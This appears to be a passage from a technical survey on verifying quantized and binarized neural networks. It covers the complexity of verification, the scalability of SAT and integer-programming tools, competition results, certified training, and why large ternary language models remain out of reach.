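Checking whether a bitwise specification can be satisfied is only NP-complete, so Henzinger and colleagues conclude that the additional hardness comes from the quantized network. They acknowledge that their specification language can express more than the linear inequalities most common in practice.

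### Which ingredient causes the hardness?

Alsmann and colleagues separate the cases that the earlier theorem combined. A linear specification is a list of linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs. Local robustness can be written in this form, using bounds on each pixel and one query for each rival class. NEXPTIME, in the last row, is like NP but allows exponentially long witnesses and checking times.

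| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions, exact arithmetic | NP-complete | not considered |
| Already stored in its finite arithmetic | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width given separately, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given separately, floating-point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given separately, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

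In the second row, the input itself is a short witness, whichever language the specification uses. Writing down even one b-bit weight takes b bits, so an input value can't be exponentially longer than the description of the network. An MNIST image with 8-bit pixels, for example, has 6,272 bits.

When the bit width is given separately, the input may be exponentially long. For fixed-point numbers, Alsmann and colleagues describe a machine that reads all the inputs and outputs from the lowest bit upwards and stores only its position, the carries and some information about rounding and activations. This takes polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. Floating-point addition must first align numbers with different exponents, which could require storing exponentially many bits. It is still open whether the general floating-point case is in PSPACE or is NEXPTIME-complete.

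Neither the richer specification language nor quantization alone explains the increase from NP to PSPACE. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the language and not to quantization, but the problem in the second row of their table uses the richer language and is still in NP. The explanation of Henzinger and colleagues fails too, because verifying a quantized network against a linear specification is in NP.

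Results on bit-vector formulas without networks show that the network does contribute something essential. *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics* (Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere, 2013) proves that satisfiability is NP-complete with only bitwise operations and equality, PSPACE-complete with shifts by one place, and NEXPTIME-complete with shifts by any constant. Without shifts, bits in different positions never interact, so a solver can reduce the bit widths to about the length of the formula. If the widths aren't exponentially large, all three versions are in NP.

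So this route to PSPACE-hardness needs exponentially wide numbers, a specification that works on individual bits, and a network that moves bits between positions.

The results of Fröhlich and colleagues also imply that the 2020 problem is harder than its theorem states. In the 2020 model, a neuron can shift its sum by any number of places, with that number written in binary. One neuron per shift is enough to express any formula of the NEXPTIME-complete kind, so verification is NEXPTIME-hard. This matches the upper bound that Henzinger and colleagues mention.

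This does not contradict the table, because Alsmann and colleagues define a network by its weights and biases alone, so shifting by a million places would take about a million bits of weights. A shift by one place should be enough for PSPACE-hardness, and it takes only a weight of 1/2 and rounding down.

Verifying other architectures can be harder even with linear specifications. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) proves the result in its title for linear constraints. A graph network accepts graphs of any size, so a counterexample needn't be short, which is probably why the problem is PSPACE-hard without a bit-vector specification.

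### The short witness for variable widths

The argument for the NP-complete entries for linear specifications and separate widths is less secure. At a width of a million bits, an input could be far longer than the description of the problem, so the proof has to show that a short satisfying input exists. Alsmann and colleagues again fix the activation pattern, combine the network and the specification into one linear program, and use the theorem that a solvable linear program has a short solution.

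They assume that quantizing the weights and constraints takes polynomial time, which isn't always true. Suppose the specification requires x = 1/3 and the format has a million fractional bits. The only allowed input is 1/3 rounded to a million binary digits, so any solution must be that long.

The theorem also applies to exact arithmetic, and its proof doesn't cover rounding. A quantized neuron computes a step function rather than a linear one even when its ReLU is active, so the linear program may have solutions that the network doesn't. For example, 3x = 1 has the short solution 1/3, but no fixed-point number satisfies it exactly.

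The result may still be true, since a witness could describe a long number as a fraction to be rounded, but the proof would need to show that this always works. This does not affect networks with a stored width, because their input is always short.

### What this means for an 8-bit network

An 8-bit network belongs in the second row of the table, so a robustness query about it is in NP. The query is also NP-hard, even at a radius of one grey level. If the original image is all black, an attack can only leave each pixel at 0 or raise it to 1, so each pixel acts as a Boolean variable. The network can compute clauses as before and combine them in pairs with ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. If the predicted class changes exactly when the final value is 1, an attack exists if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

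Combining the clauses in pairs keeps every number small. The hardness proof by Alsmann and colleagues adds up all the clauses at once, so the sum needs more bits as the formula grows, and the proof doesn't directly cover a fixed width of 8 bits.

The PSPACE-hardness theorem therefore doesn't apply to the robustness experiments in the same 2020 paper, which used a 6-bit network and limits on each pixel. It can't explain why those queries were slower than queries about real-valued networks.

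Quantization removes one easy case. A computer can verify a real-valued network with only a few ReLUs by solving one linear program for each activation pattern, but in a quantized network, fixing the pattern still leaves an integer program. Even deciding whether a single weighted sum of 0-or-1 inputs can equal an exact total is NP-complete if the weights can be arbitrarily long. But with 784 8-bit weights there are only about 200,000 totals to consider, so a computer can work out which ones are reachable.

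Rounding also gives an 8-bit neuron up to 256 possible outputs, while a ReLU has two linear pieces. This difference may matter a lot to a solver, but NP-completeness doesn't capture it. Yet the number of outputs doesn't reliably predict difficulty either, since QVIP verified 10-bit networks more easily than 6-bit ones.

Solving times also vary widely within NP. Simplifying the bit-vector formula nearly tripled the number of settled MNIST queries, and switching to integer programming gave another large speedup, but neither change affected the worst-case complexity.

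The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes a similar point in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) about P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem in NP has a fast solution. Even if the answer is no, SAT solvers could still work well on the problems people care about.

Better worst-case bounds don't necessarily help in practice either. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any general method for SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so no computer could store a formula large enough to benefit.

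## How large a network can each technique handle?

Exact methods have verified networks with up to about 62,000 hidden neurons if the activations are binary, but only about 1,000 if they have 8 bits. The first figure comes from EEV, the solver and training method of Jia and Rinard. The second comes from EQV, the integer-programming tool of Huang and colleagues, and applies only to small radii.

The table gives the largest network for each main technique. Radii are in grey levels out of 255, and "settled" includes both proofs and counterexamples unless otherwise noted.

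| Technique | Weights, activations | Solver | Hidden neurons | Dataset, radius | Limit per query | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, sequential counters (2017) | binary, binary | Glucose | 500 | MNIST, 1–5 | 300 s | 90–96% |
| SAT, shared counts (2017) | binary, binary | CryptoMiniSat | 3,000 | Traffic signs, any input | 90 min | 4 of 4, no proofs |
| Solver portfolio (2021) | binary, binary | MiniCARD, Z3 | 850 | MNIST, 1–5 | 300 s | 96–99% |
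| Case splitting (2020) | binary, partly binary | Marabou | 2 layers with 5 filters in total | Fashion-MNIST, 13–77 | 2 h | 68% |
| SAT, sparse weights (2020) | ternary, binary | Glucose | 1,100 | MNIST and two others, 1–20 | 100 s | at least 95% in all settings but one |
| EEV (2020) | ternary, binary | MiniSatCS | 62,000 | CIFAR-10, 8 | 120 s | 100% |
| One variable per threshold (2023) | ternary, five levels | MiniCARD | 400 | MNIST, 1–5 | 20 min | 98%, no proofs |
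| Simplified bit-vectors (2020) | 6-bit, 6-bit | Boolector | 96 | MNIST, 1–4 | 2 h | 12% |
| QVIP (2022) | 6-bit, 6-bit | Gurobi | 96 | MNIST, 1–4 | 2 h | 68% |
| Mixed-integer encoding (2022) | 8-bit, 8-bit | Gurobi | 512 | MNIST, 13 | 1 h | 15 of 15 |
| EQV (2023) | 8-bit, 8-bit | Gurobi, with bounds from Marabou | 1,024 | MNIST, 4 and 8 | 30 min | 89% and 18% |

Only the rows for simplified bit-vectors and QVIP cover the same queries on the same network, and their figures come from the rerun by Zhang and colleagues. The table leaves out Ising machines, which can't prove robustness, and decision diagrams, which reached 200 hidden neurons but solve the harder problem of counting adversarial inputs. It also leaves out the mixed-integer study by Lazarus and Kochenderfer, because they don't state the size of their networks.

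### Neurons, weights and non-zero weights

Papers count size in different ways. QVIP's stated maximum of 894 neurons, for example, includes the 784 input pixels and 10 outputs.

Huang and colleagues write that EQV handles networks more than twice as large as earlier methods did, but the size of the increase depends on whether input pixels count as neurons. With the pixels, their largest network has 1,818 neurons, just over twice QVIP's 894. Without them, it has 1,034, more than nine times QVIP's 110. It also has about 669,000 weights, compared with QVIP's 79,400.

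The total number of weights is also misleading for sparse networks. The sparsest ternary MNIST network in the 2020 SAT experiments has 623,000 weights, but only 20,000 are non-zero and appear in the formula. EEV's large CIFAR-10 network has about 2.5 million weights, and roughly a tenth are non-zero.

A convolutional network can have more neurons than a fully connected one but far fewer weights, because many of its neurons share the same weights. One of EQV's convolutional networks has 784 hidden neurons and about 2,000 weights, while a fully connected network in the same experiments has 100 hidden neurons and 79,400 weights. At a radius of 16, with 30 minutes per query, EQV resolved every query on the convolutional network but left 8% unresolved on the fully connected one.

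The first bit-vector encoding handled a large convolutional network with 2,238 neurons at 6 bits, but a typical query took more than three and a half hours.

### What makes a query hard

The number of neurons that interval analysis leaves undecided usually predicts how hard a network is to verify better than the total number of neurons does, because the encoder can replace the rest with constants.

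A benchmark from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, is built on this fact. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided neurons. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between 2 and 6. ReLU(z) then equals z, and the neuron needs no case split. But the same value is also

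4 + ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z)

Each new neuron can be zero or positive, so a solver may have to consider these cases separately. The proof gets harder even though the network's accuracy and robustness stay the same.

The number of undecided neurons depends on the radius. On EQV's largest network, doubling the radius from 4 to 8 grey levels raised the share of unresolved queries from 11% to 82%. At 16 levels, the share fell to 78% because attacks became easier to find.

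The number of inputs that can change also matters. The competition includes VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its queries allow only one pixel to change. A verifier that settles such a query has handled a much larger network than any in the table, but only for a tiny set of images. By contrast, the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have only 300 neurons and five inputs, yet some of the original queries on them took days.

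Training can matter more than any of these. Penalizing high thresholds during training cut EEV's mean solving time on one large MNIST network from 41 minutes to 5 milliseconds, with the same number of neurons. A technique tested on networks trained to be easy for the solver can therefore look far more scalable than one tested on ordinary networks.

Quantization itself may make verification harder. Huang and colleagues compared four quantized networks with their real-valued originals and found that more queries remained unresolved on the quantized versions. The tools may partly explain this, since verifiers for real-valued networks have been in development for many more years.

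### An independent test on traffic signs

Nearly all the results in the table come from the technique's own developers. VNN-COMP is more independent, because the organizers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the previous year's contest, teams also had to fix their tools' settings before the final test sets became public.

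One of the competition's benchmarks uses binarized networks. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan, of the West University of Timișoara, trained three convolutional networks to recognize 43 types of German road sign:

| Input image | Binary parameters | Real-valued parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,772,896 | 2,368 | 96.5% |
| 48 × 48 | 904,288 | 832 | 95.3% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.5% |

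The real-valued parameters belong to batch normalization, which the third network doesn't use. That network is also much less accurate, but it takes smaller input images and has a different architecture, so the missing batch normalization may not be the only reason.

These networks have fewer weights in total than EEV's large CIFAR-10 network. But all their weights are −1 or +1, so the largest has about seven times as many non-zero weights as EEV's. It also takes colour images with 12,288 input values, four times as many as CIFAR-10 images. Nothing in the benchmark's description suggests that Eraşcu and Postovan trained the networks to be easy to verify.

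The benchmark has 45 queries, each with a time limit of 480 seconds. They cover only nine images, three per network, at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. A successful attack at radius 1 also settles the other four queries about that image. The sample is small because the organizers limit each benchmark to six hours in total.

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, must have settled some of these queries if only the 24 benchmarks listed for the main track, including this one, counted towards its score of 2,344 points. Each benchmark is worth at most 100 points, so the other 23 could have contributed at most 2,300, and at least 44 points came from the traffic signs. Points are relative to the best tool on each benchmark, so 44 points could mean 44% of a small number of queries.

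Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was third by score and settled 2,679.

None of the best methods for binarized networks, such as EEV, CryptoMiniSat-BNN and Marabou, were among the competition's 13 entrants, so the results don't show how well those methods would do. Most entrants compute bounds over real numbers and then split into cases, and many support mainly ReLU networks.

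The rules for checking counterexamples also fit real-valued networks better. The organizers run each reported input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime in floating point, and the tool still gets full points if the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001. This tolerance allows for small rounding errors in a ReLU network, but in a binarized network a tiny error near a threshold can flip a neuron from −1 to +1 and change an output score by much more than 0.0001.

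Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although α,β-CROWN did so only once. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs of robustness as a long-term goal, and CryptoMiniSat-BNN already supplies such proofs for binary networks.

### Do current tools support quantized arithmetic?

The traffic-sign benchmark is the only one Ladner and colleagues describe that uses a quantized network. Some tools support parts of the arithmetic. PyRAT handles the floor function, so it could in principle represent a fixed-point neuron as a weighted sum, a rounding step and a clamp, but the competition doesn't test this.

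*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of Vanderbilt University's NNV verifier that can treat each weight as an interval instead of a fixed number. If the interval is wide enough to cover the rounding error, a proof also holds for the rounded weights. With b bits, the largest rounding error is half a step, or 1/2^(b+1) of the range of the weights. This is about 0.2% for 8 bits and 0.05% for 10 bits.

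One test of NNV3 used an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 256 and 256 neurons. When the weights in one layer could each change by 0.2% of their range, NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images kept their class. An earlier method proved this for 13. NNV3's method is incomplete, so the other 31 images may also keep their class.

The network has more than twice as many hidden neurons as EQV's largest, but the problem is easier because only one layer's weights change at a time, the test appears to use unaltered images, and the activations are real numbers. Tumlin and colleagues state that NNV3 doesn't yet model fixed-point inference and list it as future work. A proof from NNV3 therefore doesn't cover an 8-bit network whose activations are rounded as well as its weights.

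The competition's new query format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe several networks in one query, whereas the old format could describe only one. Users can now write a query in a standard format to check whether a quantized network stays close to the original. QEBVerif checks the same property but uses its own format.

### What giving up completeness buys

Interval analysis takes only about as long as running the network twice, so it scales to networks that no solver can handle, but its bounds are often too loose to prove the property. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, gives a rough idea of how much an incomplete verifier misses. It runs a standard gradient-based attack and then computes bounds tighter than plain intervals, but never splits into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many.

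That comparison is somewhat unfair to incomplete methods because several benchmarks exclude queries that simple bounds could already prove. A random sample of images would include more of these easy queries.

Certified training aims to make the loose bounds sufficient for a proof. Suppose interval analysis puts the correct class's score between 9 and 14 and a rival's between 5 and 11. The ranges overlap, so the analysis can't prove robustness, even though the rival may never win. Training with interval bound propagation computes these ranges for each image and penalizes the overlap. If the ranges become 10 to 13 and 4 to 8, interval analysis alone proves that the correct class wins. However, the network must be simple enough for crude bounds to work, which usually lowers its accuracy.

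Rounding has no useful gradient, which causes a problem for interval bound propagation. *Quantization-Aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to multi-bit networks. Its training procedure computes interval bounds for the integer network, so a successful bound applies to the quantized network, not just its full-precision version. The paper also describes a complete verifier that runs entirely on a graphics processor. A user can try the fast bounds first and run a full search only if they fail.

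Certified training for real-valued networks has since advanced. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained networks with a method that combines interval bounds with ordinary adversarial training. The table compares his standard seven-layer networks with EEV's large network on CIFAR-10.

| Radius | Network | Test accuracy | Verifiable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | EEV, large | 47.4% | 30.5% |
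| 2/255 | Real-valued, certified training | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | EEV, large | 35.0% | 22.6% |
| 8/255 | Real-valued, certified training | 57.2% | 35.5% |

In 2020, EEV's large network had slightly higher verifiable accuracy at 8/255 than the real-valued networks of the time. It is now 13 percentage points behind newer real-valued networks. Those networks have a different architecture and benefit from six more years of research on training, so quantization may explain only part of the gap. The proofs for the newer networks also ignore floating-point rounding.

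They are also slow to verify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six such networks, including two for the photograph dataset TinyImageNet, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5% of the queries timed out, and on one network 14% did. EEV solved all its queries, taking about 0.01 seconds per query on average, not counting setup.

NNV3 can also give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. It draws random inputs from the allowed set, runs the network on them, and estimates a range that should contain the outputs. In a test on an object detector, it guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of random inputs produce outputs within that range. Checking each property took about two minutes. The method only needs to run the network, so it could work on a quantized network of any size without encoding its arithmetic.

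But a random sample is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker, who can choose the worst input. If each of 784 pixels can change by up to one grey level in either direction, 0.1% of the allowed images is still more than 10^370 images. All of them could be adversarial without contradicting the guarantee.

### The distance to deployed models

Quantized networks in everyday use are much larger than those that exact methods can verify. ResNet-18, an image classifier that Li and colleagues gave ternary weights, has about 11.7 million parameters and 150,528 input values. It has about 17 times as many parameters as there are weights in EQV's largest network, and nearly 200 times as many inputs.

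Language models are even further beyond the sizes these techniques have handled. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, released in 2025, has about two billion parameters, roughly 3,000 times as many as EQV's largest network. Its weights are mostly ternary and its activations have 8 bits, so it belongs in the "ternary, multi-bit" row of the first section's table. There seems to be no formal proof of robustness for this or any other language model with ternary weights, and none of the studies in this section's first table tested a language model.

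Ternary language models are hard to verify because of their attention layers as well as their size. Ternary weights turn most of the multiplications into additions, which suits both SAT and integer programming, but attention multiplies activations by each other. Both factors depend on the input, so the product isn't a linear constraint, and a bit-vector solver needs a full multiplication circuit for it. Attention also uses exponentials, which a solver would have to replace with bounds or a lookup table.

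Even real-valued transformers are hard for current verifiers. The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads. NNV3 doesn't support attention or models that generate text one token at a time. But Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 paper by the NeuralSAT team on verifying large GPT models.

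Text also needs a different definition of robustness, because a word can't change by one grey level. One option requires the model's next token to stay the same when someone replaces a given token in the prompt. BitNet's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a computer could test every replacement for one position. If the device always computes the same result for the same prompt, this test would amount to a proof without any solver. At 100 runs per second, it would take about 21 minutes for one position, about five years for two, and more than 600,000 years for three.
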